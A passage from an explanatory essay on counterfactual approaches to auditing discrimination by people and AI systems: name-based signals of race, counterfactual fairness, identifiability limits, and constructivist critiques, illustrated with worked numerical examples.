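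Weinberger concludes that a claim about the effect of gender has no clear causal meaning once the list of signals has no clear end. It then becomes hard to distinguish how Clinton would have fared as a man from how society treats male and female politicians. Voice conversion changes a recording in roughly the way the actors changed the debate. An auditor who converts a woman's voice to a man's has to decide whether to change her intonation too.

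Other parts of a picture also contribute to the signal. *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research* (Rose, 2022) describes an experiment in which people were more likely to classify a face as White when it appeared above a suit and tie than above a janitor's overalls. An image editor that changes only the face may therefore produce a strong racial signal in one photograph and a weak one in another, depending on the clothing.

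### What names convey

Names are the easiest signal to test, because researchers can ask people what they infer from them. A survey of this kind led Bertrand and Mullainathan to drop Maurice and Jerome, two disproportionately African-American names. Surnames also differ in how closely they track race. According to Wasow and Sen's slides, about 90 percent of Americans called Washington are Black, compared with 75 percent of those called Jefferson, and 97 percent of those called Krueger are White.

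However, population shares are a poor guide to what readers infer. Rose describes a study by the sociologist Michael Gaddis of the first names Bria and Tamika. About 80 percent of the girls with each name appear as Black on birth records, but mothers of Brias were nearly four times as likely to have some college education. Fewer than 30 percent of Gaddis's respondents associated Bria with being Black, compared with close to 90 percent for Tamika. An auditor who picked both names from birth records would have two very different treatments.

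Rose calls the difference in perceived race between two applicants the racial "first stage" and argues that researchers should measure it instead of relying on the race recorded in their data. To see why this matters, suppose an employer calls back 10 percent of applicants it perceives as White and 6 percent of those it perceives as Black, and that nothing else about the name affects its decision. Suppose also that no reader perceives Molly as Black, and round Gaddis's figures to 30 and 90 percent.

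| Name | Readers who infer that she is Black | Callback rate | Gap with Molly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molly | 0% | 10.0% | – |
| Bria | 30% | 8.8% | 1.2 points |
| Tamika | 90% | 6.4% | 3.6 points |

The employer discriminates to the same degree in every row, but the gap measured with the name Bria is a third of the gap measured with Tamika. Dividing each gap by its first stage corrects for this, since 1.2 / 0.3 and 3.6 / 0.9 both give 4 points, the true effect of perceived race.

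The correction fails if Tamika also suggests poverty. Suppose that half of all readers think Tamika comes from a poor family, and that the employer calls back such applicants 2 points less often. The gap grows to 4.6 points, and dividing by 0.9 gives 5.1, which is too high. This is a real risk, because Gaddis's stronger signal of race was also the name whose bearers had less-educated mothers. Rose's interpretation is that many respondents associated being Black more closely with social class than with the demographic record. If so, satisfying the first condition by choosing names that everybody recognises as Black can make the second harder to satisfy.

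Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite work by Fryer and Levitt, by Gaddis and by Simonsohn as showing that distinctively Black names lead people to form beliefs about social and economic status. They also cite studies on beliefs about criminal records. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for a class effect and found none, but their check could have detected only a strong one. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann dispute that class is a contaminant at all, because they regard such beliefs as part of what it is to perceive race.

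The rest of the file also affects the first stage. Rose suggests that the racial contrast between an Emily and a Latisha may be much weaker if both graduated with top honours in mathematics from Harvard. American survey data on wages show a similar effect. The wage gap between Black and White workers shrinks considerably when researchers compare people with the same education, region and test scores. But Black and White workers matched in this way also differ less in skin shade and in how often listeners classify their speech as Black. Rose calculates that if speech determines social identity, the controls explain 40 percent less of the gap than they seem to. An auditor who uses only outstanding résumés may find a small gap partly because the résumés have weakened the signal.

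### What perception means when a model decides

Greiner and Rubin wrote about people, for whom perceiving race is a mental event. A language model converts a name into numbers and computes an output from them. An auditor does not need to decide whether this is perception, because the signal view requires only that the system somehow link the name to a group and that the output depend on that link.

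The simplest way to measure what the names signal is to ask the system, in a separate session, for the likely race, age, schooling and family income of a person with each name. This improves on Bertrand and Mullainathan's survey because the auditor can question the system that makes the decisions. The answers may still mislead. Developers often train models to avoid guessing a person's race, and a refusal doesn't show that race has no influence on a salary estimate. A model may also guess a person's race accurately but not use it in the decision.

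A researcher with access to the numbers inside a model can train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict from them the race associated with a name. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the researcher can alter the numbers so that the model processes "Lakeisha Brooks" with the internal pattern typical of White names, and see whether the decision changes. This comes as close as possible to Greiner and Rubin's treatment, because it changes what the model infers from the name and leaves the file alone. But the pattern may include class as well as race, so the second condition has to be tested again inside the model.

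An auditor without such access can vary the signal instead. Weinberger points out that if an effect is due to race, different signals of race should in principle reveal it. The auditor could use a hundred names, a mention of a Black students' society, and a plain statement of race like the one in Gaebler and colleagues' imagined police report. If the gap grows with how strongly each signal conveys race, the case for an effect of race becomes much stronger. If a few names account for most of the gap, the system is probably responding to something particular to those names. A plain statement avoids the quirks of any one name, but few job applications contain one, and a model may handle a stated race differently from an inferred one.

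An auditor can also control the timing that Greiner described. Most language models process text from left to right, so their processing of each word depends only on that word and the ones before it. If the name is at the top of an application, it can affect how the model processes the degree, the work history and the career gap. If the name is at the end, the model processes those details identically in both versions, and only the processing from the name onward can differ. A gap that shrinks when the name moves to the end suggests that the name had affected how the model processed the rest of the file, provided that moving a neutral detail in the same way has no such effect. In Brooks's file, though, the college and the neighbourhood would already have signalled her race before the model reached her name.

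## The view that a counterfactual must include the consequences of group membership

If an auditor changes only the name on Lakeisha Brooks's application, the rest of the file still describes the life of a Black woman in Washington. If she had been born White, her parents might have lived in another part of the city, and she might have gone to a different college or never taken two years off to care for her mother. On this view, the auditor should compare Brooks with the White woman she might have been, rather than with a White woman who has the same record. No file exists for the woman she might have been, so the auditor has to build one from an explicit model of what race causes.

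### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this idea into a criterion for systems that make predictions or decisions. They start from Pearl's *structural causal model*, which has three parts:

- the observed variables, namely the protected attribute A (such as race) and everything else on record, X
- background factors U, which nobody observes and which no observed variable causes
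- an equation for each observed variable, stating how its causes and the background factors produce its value

Let Ŷ(A←a′) be the output the system would give a person if A had been a′. The system is *counterfactually fair* if, for every person with attribute a and record x, every other value a′ and every possible output y,

P( Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a ) = P( Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a )

Both sides refer to the same person, whose actual record x is evidence about that person's U. Pearl's method for calculating the right-hand side has three steps:

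1. *Abduction*: infer the background factors from the actual record.
2. *Action*: set A to the other value.
3. *Prediction*: keep the background factors as they were, recompute everything that depends on A, and run the system on the result.

One of their examples is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of a certain race also tend to prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge that group, even if it doesn't know anyone's race. An audit that changed the customer's race but left the car red would miss the overcharge. The three steps would reveal it, because changing the race can also change the colour of the car.

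Kusner and colleagues do not reject name swaps. They regard race as shorthand for many more specific interventions, and they read experiments with randomised names as interventions on one aspect of race, "race perception", which is close to Greiner and Rubin's position. Their view also means that a system can ignore names completely and still fail the criterion by relying on something that racial disadvantage has already changed.

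"Counterfactual Fairness" tested the criterion on survey data about 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from race, sex, college grades and entrance-test scores. Its model assumed that race, sex and an unobserved quantity called knowledge all affect grades. Recomputing students' records for a different race shifted the predictions, even for a predictor that never used race or sex. Changing sex made little difference, because sex had little influence on grades in the fitted model. Predictors that used only the inferred background factors were slightly less accurate, with typical errors of 0.918 and 0.929, against 0.873 for a predictor that used everything.

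### One test score, two verdicts

Suppose that a test score follows the equation

score = 60 + 10U − 5A

where U stands for a person's preparation and A = 1 marks a group whose worse schools cost its members five points. A candidate with A = 1 scores 65. Since 65 = 60 + 10U − 5, her U is 1, and with A = 0 she would have scored 70. A college admits everyone with 68 or more and never learns anyone's group.

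| Comparison | Actual candidate | Version with A = 0 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score held at 65 | 65, rejected | 65, rejected | Group makes no difference |
| Score recomputed | 65, rejected | 70, admitted | Group changes the decision |

Both calculations are correct. Holding the score fixed shows that the college treats equal scores equally, while recomputing it shows that the college passes on a disadvantage that arose years earlier. The recomputed comparison doesn't show that the college responds to group membership, because the college has no information about it. An auditor who reports only that comparison may therefore blame the audited system for a disadvantage that arose at school.

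Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, named the two comparisons *ceteris paribus* ("with all else equal") and *mutatis mutandis* ("with the appropriate adjustments being made"). Their example is Clara, whose university denied her tenure because she had published only 12 papers. Mike was also denied tenure with 12 papers, so her claim of discrimination fails if she is compared with him. But Clara is a mother, and research suggests that motherhood reduces the number of papers women publish. If it reduced hers by about six, her comparator would be Vincent, who got tenure with 18. Álvarez and Ruggieri argue that any choice of comparator involves a judgement about which people count as similar, and they don't say that Vincent is the right choice.

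European law has two categories that roughly match the all-else-equal and adjusted comparisons. Direct discrimination means that the decision uses the protected attribute, and Álvarez and Ruggieri accept that an all-else-equal comparison can uncover it. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral criterion disadvantages a group, which the adjusted comparison picks up. An organisation can sometimes justify indirect discrimination by showing a legitimate goal and proportionate means, so a gap in the adjusted comparison does not by itself prove unlawful discrimination.

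In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Álvarez and Ruggieri (2023) built the adjusted comparison into an existing test called *situation testing*. In the original test, the auditor takes a rejected woman, finds the women and the men whose records are most like hers, and checks whether the women's rejection rate is higher. In the counterfactual version, the auditor first computes the record she would have had as a man, then looks for men whose records resemble that one. In their loan example, a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048 would have had a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852 as a man. Álvarez and Ruggieri classify Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment as an all-else-equal comparison.

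Álvarez and Ruggieri ran both tests on the law school data, using an invented admission rule based only on college grades and test scores. With groups of 50 neighbours, the ordinary test flagged 61 possible cases of racial discrimination and the counterfactual test flagged 337. For sex, the figures were 229 and 253. The tests differ more for race because, in the fitted equations, being non-white lowers an applicant's combined score by about 2 points, while being female lowers it by less than 0.2. The rule treats applicants with equal scores the same, so the ordinary test's 61 cases can only come from neighbours whose scores were not quite equal.

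Researchers do not always distinguish the two comparisons. *Counterfactual fairness* should refer to the recomputed score of 70, but the survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes it as consistency when the demographic information changes and other attributes stay constant, which gives 65. The credit decision audit *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) rejects flipping the attribute alone, because many other features are correlated with it. It avoids a causal model by matching each person with real members of the other group who have similar finances, as Mike is matched with Clara, and it claims no causal validity.

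### Generators built on a causal graph

Computing a new salary takes one equation, but a new photograph needs a generator as well. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, combined the two. Their simplest graph runs from youth to grey hair to the image. If an auditor makes a young man old, his hair may have to turn grey too. Their system follows Pearl's steps closely:

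1. An encoder, a network that compresses a photograph, turns the image x and its labelled attributes a into a list of numbers that stands for everything else about the image.
2. A model of the attributes makes the requested change and updates whatever depends on it, giving new attributes a′.
3. A generator draws a new image from the list of numbers and the new attributes.

The new image is G(E(x, a), a′), where E is the encoder and G the generator. The encoder loses some detail, so Dash and colleagues compared each counterfactual with the generator's reconstruction of the original photograph rather than with the photograph itself. This keeps the generator's general flaws out of the comparison. They found that a classifier trained to predict whether faces were attractive was biased with respect to pale skin but not wearing a necklace.

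They also proved that the images are counterfactuals in Pearl's sense, assuming that both the attribute model and the image generator are correct. They acknowledge that a counterfactual requires the true graph and the true equations, and that the equations usually can't be known. They therefore took the graph as given and estimated the equations from data within a restricted family. If an auditor's graph had no arrow from age to glasses, making a face older would not add glasses, and a system that penalised glasses could pass a test for age bias.

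Later systems use diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, describe a trade-off between making the causal change faithfully and keeping the person recognisable. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) adds causal control to an existing text-to-image model. The paper tests the first step by reversing each edit and checking whether the original image returns, but cautions that good recovery does not guarantee a correct counterfactual.

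These graphs mostly describe what is visible in a picture. A graph for Brooks's application would need equations for how race affects neighbourhoods, colleges and the need to care for a parent. The census experiment by Chatzi and colleagues did without such equations by having Llama 3 regenerate each person's occupation, income and education after their sex was switched, with the same random numbers serving as U. But Llama 3 generated these consequences from patterns it had learned, which may be stereotypes. The language model that moved Brooks from Howard to Maryland has the same weakness. On this view, it was acceptable to change her college, but no stated equation led to Maryland, so nobody can check or dispute that choice.

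### What the data cannot determine

Kusner and colleagues warned that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, and that even experiments on every variable would not single out the true one. The test-score example shows how much can depend on this. Suppose that U follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores then average 60 in one group and 55 in the other, with a standard deviation of 10 in both. Now let ρ be the correlation between the score a person would get with A = 0 and the score the same person would get with A = 1. The equation above assumes that ρ is 1. Other values fit the data equally well:

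| ρ | Expected score with A = 0 for the candidate who scored 65 | Chance that she reaches 68 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 65 | 36% |
| 0 | 60 | 21% |
| −1 | 50 | 0% |

Every row makes the same predictions about the scores in both groups. Even an experiment that assigned people to groups at birth would not help, because we would still observe each person in only one group. A value of −1 is absurd because it would make the best students in one group the worst in the other, but it is hard to say whether 0.5 or 1 is closer to the truth.

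The average effect is much more stable. About 21 percent of the first group pass and 10 percent of the second, a gap of 11.5 points. If nothing else causes both group membership and scores, the average effect of recomputing the second group's scores is also 11.5 points, whatever ρ is. The auditor could have found this by subtracting the real pass rates, without generating counterfactuals.

The generated records add a claim about individuals. With ρ at 1, 11.5 percent of the second group would gain a place and nobody would lose one. With ρ at 0, about 19 percent would gain and 8 percent would lose. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026), which deals with cases where the causal graph is in doubt, uses separate rates for positive and negative switches between people and their counterfactuals, and these are the figures that vary with ρ. Kusner and colleagues had good reason to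 define fairness for individuals, but data cannot supply the claim about individuals.

De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025) make the same complaint about image generators in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*. A counterfactual is *identified* if every model that fits the observed data produces the same result. They write that many earlier generators have no strategy for ensuring identification and "cannot support causal claims".

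To fix this, they assume that people keep their rank within their group. The candidate with 65 is one standard deviation above her group's average, so her counterpart scores 70, one standard deviation above the other group's average. An image has thousands of values and no single ranking, so they use optimal transport, which finds the map that turns one distribution into another with the least total movement. They prove that, under stated conditions, there is only one such map and that it extends the idea of keeping rank to images.

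In a test with known answers, their model was given a single point on an ellipse and had to produce the rest of the ellipse. Its error was under 1 percent, compared with 607 percent for an earlier method. On chest X-rays, where nobody knows the true counterfactual, their edits did better than earlier ones on standard checks, such as whether reversing an edit restores the original. They stress that passing these checks is not evidence of causal validity.

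The theorem gives a unique answer once someone accepts the assumption about rank, but it doesn't show that a student near the top of a disadvantaged group would also have been near the top of the other. An alternative is to report a range of answers. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) does this for scores that predict reoffending, in a model with race, birthplace and prior criminal record. For the candidate in the table, the expected score ranges from 50 to 70. An auditor who assumes that ρ is at least 0.5 could narrow the range to between 65 and 70.

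### Checking an edit with a classifier

When the true counterfactual is unavailable, researchers often train a classifier to check whether the edited file shows the intended attribute, much as the *VoiceBBQ* team checked the gender and accent of its voices. Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues tested this practice on simulated brain scans in *Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models*. They produced images of 2,002 artificial subjects, each with and without a small deformation in one brain region, so they knew exactly what a correct edit would look like.

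They trained two generators, MACAW and HVAE, to add the deformation, and gave both the same causal model. HVAE was more accurate when the generated images were compared with the true ones. It usually made almost exactly the intended change, while MACAW's success varied widely and it altered more of the rest of the brain. The classifier's results, however, clearly favoured MACAW. The classifier detected the deformation in all of the true images, 98.0 percent of MACAW's and 83.9 percent of HVAE's, and it missed the deformation in some HVAE images where it was nearly perfect.

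Stanley and colleagues warn that such a classifier may learn a shortcut, relying on a feature that tends to accompany the attribute. A perfect score on real images doesn't rule this out, since their classifier had one. Their study covers only two generators and one anatomical change, so the reversal may be unusual, but it shows that a high pass rate can coexist with large off-target changes. A classifier is even less useful for judging consequences, because scores of 60 and 70 are both ordinary for someone with A = 0, and no classifier can determine which one the candidate would have.

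### Whether the criterion reduces to equal outcomes

*Demographic parity* requires a system's outputs to have the same distribution in every group. A college, for example, would have to admit the same share of applicants from each group. Critics consider this crude because it can allow unfair treatment of individuals, and counterfactual fairness seemed better. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that the two are almost the same.

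Half of their argument has wide support. In the usual models, the background factors have the same distribution in every group. If changing a person's group never changes the output, then the output depends only on those factors, so it must also have the same distribution in every group. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same result for a model of graduate admissions at Berkeley with no hidden common causes. The result is awkward there because Berkeley's overall figures are famously misleading. Women had a lower admission rate overall, but the association between gender and admission disappears when researchers compare applicants to the same department.

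The other half is the claim that any system with demographic parity can also count as counterfactually fair. In their proof, Rosenblatt and Witter define the system's own output as the background factor, so changing the group leaves the output unchanged by definition. Silva (2024), who also helped develop the 2017 criterion, objected in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that calling a number a background factor doesn't make it a cause of anything.

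Silva's counterexample uses the test scores above. Suppose a college ranks candidates by how many standard deviations they are above or below their own group's average. The rankings have the same distribution in both groups, so the college satisfies demographic parity. The candidate who scored 65 gets a 1. If ρ is 1, she would also have got a 1 in the other group, so the college is counterfactually fair. If ρ is 0.5, she would have got 0.5 on average in the other group, so the college is not counterfactually fair.

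The disagreement is largely about whether the causal model is a free choice. Rosenblatt and Witter consider someone who has a system but no causal model and can build any model they like. In an audit, that freedom would make the test uninformative, because the owner of any system with equal outcomes could choose a causal model under which it passes. Silva is right that the criterion refers to a model of how the world works.

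Rosenblatt and Witter's practical point is harder to dismiss, because nobody can check the part of the model that separates the two criteria. They also report that two simple methods for achieving equal outcomes beat three existing methods for counterfactual fairness on fairness, accuracy and speed. Silva disputes that comparison, partly because one of the three existing methods only dropped race and sex from the inputs, an approach the original paper had argued against.

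### Who gets into the data

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, accept the framework but doubt that the usual models can describe the people in real datasets. Those models imply that if the men who applied to law school had been born female, they would as a group look like the women who applied. Fawkes and colleagues give the example of the 1950s, when most men at college would probably not have gone if they had been born female, and so would have had no grades to recompute.

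They could prove the point for one dataset, Adult, which researchers often use to test fairness methods. It contains 1994 US census records of people whose working hours and earnings exceed a minimum. Women are in it at a little under half the rate of men. If the usual models were correct, a woman's chance of being in the data would be that fraction of the chance she would have had as a man, so it could never be more than about half. But any woman in the census who worked and earned enough is certain to be in it, so no model of the usual kind can be right about these people, whatever its equations.

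This analysis leaves out race because a child's race at birth is already correlated with the family's wealth, education and neighbourhood, and even the general population doesn't resemble a randomised experiment.

Another of their examples is a disability that halves the time a person can study. Someone who has it and still earns good enough grades to apply to law school is probably exceptional. A model fitted to applicants would compare that person with an average applicant who has no disability, and so miss what is exceptional about them. Silva replied that a fair predictor can combine the scores a candidate would get with and without the disability. If the disability never raises anyone's score, the disabled candidate will rank at least as high as a non-disabled candidate with the same actual score.

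"At least as high" allows a tie, and a model fitted only to applicants may well produce one. If only exceptional disabled students apply, the two groups' scores may look alike, and the fitted equation will then estimate that the disability does not lower scores. Silva's reply shows what the criterion can do with a correct model, but the original objection is that a correct model is hard to get. Silva agrees that selection is an extremely important problem.

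Fawkes and colleagues also consider a more modest reading, in which the counterfactual is the same applicant with a different sex at the moment of application. The grades and test scores already exist by then, so the auditor should change only the applicant's sex and recompute nothing. Greiner proposed this timing for decision-makers, and it again results in the name swap. On this reading, choosing between 65 and 70 means choosing when in the candidate's life the change takes place.

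### What the criterion would do to decisions

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, simulated admissions at a college that valued both graduation and diversity. Some of the 100,000 applicants came from a group with fewer educational opportunities. The best policy that satisfied counterfactual fairness was a lottery in which every applicant had the same chance, whatever their test score. Other policies produced more graduates and also admitted more students from the disadvantaged group. The paper also proves that, for almost every possible population, any policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness has an alternative that every decision-maker with preferences of this general kind would prefer.

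The criterion results in a lottery because it requires the applicant with the best chance of admission to have the same chance, on average, as all the people she might have been in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if everyone in it has the maximum. If she might have had any score at all, then everyone in the other group must have the same chance as she does. The same argument, starting from someone in that group, shows that everyone in her own group must have that chance too.

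The conclusion does not follow if group membership shifts every score by the same amount, as in the equation with −5A. The college can then set pass marks of 68 and 63, and the candidate with 65 gets in. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such regular effects to be rare. The two pass marks require ρ in the earlier table to be 1. At intermediate values, any score can go with any other, which leads to the lottery. Whether the college may use test scores at all therefore depends on an assumption about ρ that no data can test.

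Some researchers relax the criterion by allowing race to affect decisions through certain routes. A college might allow race to affect admission through how well prepared an applicant is, but not through access to test coaching. This *path-specific fairness* fits many people's judgements better, but in the simulation it also led to a lottery.

These results count against using the criterion as a rule for making decisions. They matter less if an auditor uses it only to measure how far past disadvantage affects decisions. Even then, the auditor should not treat a pass as a recommendation, because a lottery would pass and a college that enrolled more disadvantaged students by using test scores could fail.

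Silva softens the objection by distinguishing predictions from decisions. Counterfactual fairness constrains a prediction, which an institution can then combine with other aims, such as a minimum intake from some background. Silva also admits that a fair prediction doesn't change the real risk. A business owner who faces local prejudice may be more likely to default on a loan, and a lender who ignores this may not be helping the owner. Silva suggests that governments or charities should share the cost of such failures, so that it doesn't fall mainly on the borrower.

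## The view that the group cannot be separated from the rest of the person

Pearl, Greiner and Rubin, and Weinberger all treat race, or something that stands in for it, as separate from the rest of the person. Constructivist critics reject that separation because they count the social meaning of names, colleges and neighbourhoods as part of race itself.

### Race and its signs

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) describes how researchers usually imagine two identical people, "treat" one of them with being Black, and call a worse outcome for that person discrimination. Holland objected that nobody can administer this treatment. Kohler-Hausmann thinks the objection misses the point, because experimenters found a way around it long ago. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white makeup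 to see how people in New York treat a white man. Audit studies work in much the same way, but they signal race with a name instead of makeup.

On this argument, the main error is to assume that makeup or a new name can change somebody's race and nothing else. That assumption reduces race to skin colour, a name, or whichever sign people happen to use. Constructivists hold that American racial categories grew out of slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregated housing and schools, and that this history turned certain features of appearance into marks of social position. These marks also shape how people interpret everything else they learn about someone, so two applicants with the same record but different races differ in more than one way.

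Kohler-Hausmann adds that discrimination is a *thick ethical concept*, one that both describes and judges an act. Cruelty is another such concept, and measuring pain is not enough to identify it, since dentists cause pain too. Similarly, a finding that race affected an outcome does not show whether anyone wronged the applicant. To determine that, a researcher also needs an account of the practices and meanings that make up the racial category, and a moral theory of fair treatment.

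### The modularity problem

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, directed this argument at causal graphs. Their example is Pearl's graph of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women more often applied to the competitive departments. It amounts to two equations:

department = f(sex)

admission = g(sex, department)

To isolate the direct effect of sex, a researcher imagines making everyone apply to mathematics, then compares admissions with sex set to male and with sex set to female. This step requires *modularity*, the assumption that each equation describes a separate mechanism, so changing one leaves the others intact.

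Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that modularity commits the researcher to treating sex as a feature that exists apart from its social consequences and would mean the same without them, as having size 8 feet would. They argue that many of these supposed effects of sex are part of what it is to be a woman in a given society. If being steered away from mathematics is one such part, then a graph that treats sex and choice of department as separate variables makes the same mistake as a graph in which being a bachelor causes being unmarried.

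An employer who refused to hire people with attached earlobes would be irrational, but few of us would equate this with refusing to hire women. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the difference lies in the social meaning of sex, which a purely physical variable leaves out. They propose diagramming what constitutes a group instead of what the group causes. A researcher could use such a diagram to ask how the meaning of being a woman would change if one of its parts were different. An auditor would still have to turn the diagram into files that a system can process.

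Audits of language models often state the modular assumption explicitly. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) writes an input as a list of coordinates, changes one of them, such as a racial indicator, and attributes the whole difference in output to that change. Yang and colleagues describe the intuition behind such tests as a wish to "surgically edit" a single factor. Attributing the difference to the edit can be sound as a claim about the input, but constructivists object when the auditor then calls the edited coordinate the applicant's race.

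### Ten assumptions to defend

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, brought the critique to the people who build and test these systems. They imagine that an algorithm has refused Nora's mortgage application. "If Nora had earned $60,000 instead of $40,000, she would have got the loan" is easy to understand, but "If Nora had not been Latina, she would have got the loan" is hard to understand until someone specifies what else about her would be different.

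Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that a counterfactual about a person's race needs a theory of what race is. Sceptics deny that races exist, which leaves nothing to vary. Constructivists regard race as a product of history and power, which nobody can vary in isolation. The view that race is a biological attribute fits the method, but Kasirzadeh and Smart reject it as scientifically outdated. They also reject the reply by Kusner and colleagues that experimenters can vary "race perception", because people who disagree about what race is will also disagree about what perceiving it involves.

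Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the method of Kusner and colleagues. Kasirzadeh and Smart say that counterfactual fairness keeps everything about a person the same except the protected attribute, but the method recomputes whatever depends on that attribute. Kasirzadeh and Smart also ask how a modeller knows which features depend on race, and that question fully applies to the method.

They don't want researchers to give up counterfactuals. They ask modellers to state and defend ten assumptions, which an auditor of Lakeisha Brooks's application could put like this:

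| Assumption | Question for the auditor |
|---|---|
| Ontological perspective | What is race? |
| Ontological choice | Which account of race does the audit adopt, and why? |
| Ontological knowledge | Whom did the auditor consult about it? |
| Semantic choice | Does "had Brooks been White" refer to the most similar possible situation or to the result of a causal model? |
| Evaluation reliability | Would the other approach give a different verdict? |
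| Similarity choice | What makes Molly Sullivan similar to Brooks, and what does that choice sacrifice? |
| Comparison criteria | What justifies keeping almost everything about Brooks except race? |
| Idealisation | What does a variable with a few values leave out? |
| Context | How does race work in hiring, and does this conflict with varying it alone? |
| Ethical and social harm | Could the chosen account of race make injustice harder to fight? |

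Every rewrite in a generated file reflects some answer to the questions about similarity and comparison, even if no one chose that answer.

### One perception or two

The usual retreat from these difficulties is to study perceived race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann examined it in 2024, using Gaebler and colleagues' example of the prosecutor. With the rest of the file written in, the formula for the effect is

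effect = average of [ Y(D = b, X = x) − Y(D = w, X = x) ]

where Y is the charging decision, D is the race that the prosecutor perceives (Black or White) and X is everything else in the file, such as a record of no previous arrests. The comma implies that the prosecutor perceives two separate things, a race and a record.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explain their doubt with a story about an anthropologist who visits a society that believes in witches and shows people a woman moving her lips and waving a small stick. Some viewers see her with warts and a pointy hat, and others with a flat hat and no warts. The movements are identical, but the first group sees a witch casting a spell with a wand, while the second sees a lady talking to herself and waving a branch. Describing both as "the same behaviour, plus or minus witchhood" leaves out what frightened the first group.

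They cite psychological research that suggests race can work in the same way. Kunda and Thagard found that people are readier to interpret a push as violent when they take the person pushing to be Black. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore rewrite the formula without the comma:

effect = average of [ Y(D = b D_X = b_x) − Y(D = w D_X = w_x) ]

Here b_x means a Black person's record of x, and w_x means a White person's. They compare this to reading the word "effect", which does not affect a reader the way "e" and "ffect" would in combination.

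Both formulas describe the same experiment and give the same number, because the prosecutors receive the same files, but the interpretation differs. With the comma, the number is the effect of race among people with equal records. Without it, the records are equal on paper but may mean different things to the prosecutors.

An auditor can investigate whether an AI system works like this prosecutor. A scoring formula that deducts ten points for each arrest gives an arrest the same weight whoever has it, so the comma does no harm. But a name at the top of a file can affect how a language model processes the rest, so the version without the comma may describe it better. The auditor could ask the system to summarise Brooks's career gap under both names and check whether it describes "two years caring for my mother" the same way. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann welcome such work, as long as researchers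 state and support their assumptions about what a perception of race contains.

### An effect of race or a wrong

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find that researchers often treat measuring the effect of perceived race and measuring discrimination as the same aim. They quote Grossman, Nyarko and Goel, who describe how studies adjust for criminal record and socioeconomic status so that any remaining gap reflects race. The evidence on names makes it implausible that perceiving someone as Black brings no beliefs about crime or money. If it does bring such beliefs, a researcher who removes their influence is no longer measuring the whole effect of perceived race. The adjustment then makes sense only if it reflects a view about which people deserve equal treatment, and studies seldom state that view.

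If a feature lies outside the treatment and distorts the comparison, it is a confounder, and the researcher should hold it equal. If it is part of the treatment, holding it equal removes some of what the study set out to measure. Researchers cannot use statistics to determine whether beliefs about class or criminal record are confounders or part of the treatment.

Matching two people on one trait can unintentionally make them differ in another way. Suppose a study tells prosecutors that one White and one Black arrestee were both picked up in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn. The shared location is meant to make the two alike, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that it also makes the White arrestee surprising and the Black arrestee unsurprising.

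Previous arrests raise the same difficulty. Suppose equal shares of Black and White people have broken the law, but the police arrest Black people more readily.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Have broken the law | 50% | 50% |
| Previously arrested, among those who have | 30% | 60% |
| Previously arrested, among those who have not | 5% | 20% |
| Have broken the law, among people with a previous arrest | 86% | 75% |
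| Have broken the law, among people with none | 42% | 33% |

The same record is now weaker evidence against a Black defendant than against a White one. A prosecutor who treats equal records equally therefore overestimates the Black defendant's guilt relative to the White defendant's. A prosecutor who interprets the records accurately has to take race into account, and will be harsher on a White defendant with the same record. An audit with matched files would find no bias in the first prosecutor and bias against White people in the second.

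Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors charged Black and White arrestees with matching files at similar rates, and took this as evidence that perceived race had a limited effect. Their measure excludes any discrimination in the arrest itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that no procedure can remove earlier discrimination from the effect of race, because that discrimination helps to give race its meaning for the prosecutor. They also cite a study by Kohler-Hausmann in which prosecutors charged White people arrested for minor offences more often than Black people with matching files. Whether that shows discrimination against White people depends on how prosecutors ought to interpret the files.

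Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not dispute the conclusions many people draw from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, but they think those conclusions rest on moral and sociological premises as well as good method. They consider it risky to credit the method alone, because a study with equally good methods may one day support the other side. In the litigation over Harvard's admissions, the experts for both parties measured racial "tips" and "penalties" without defending the baseline they used.

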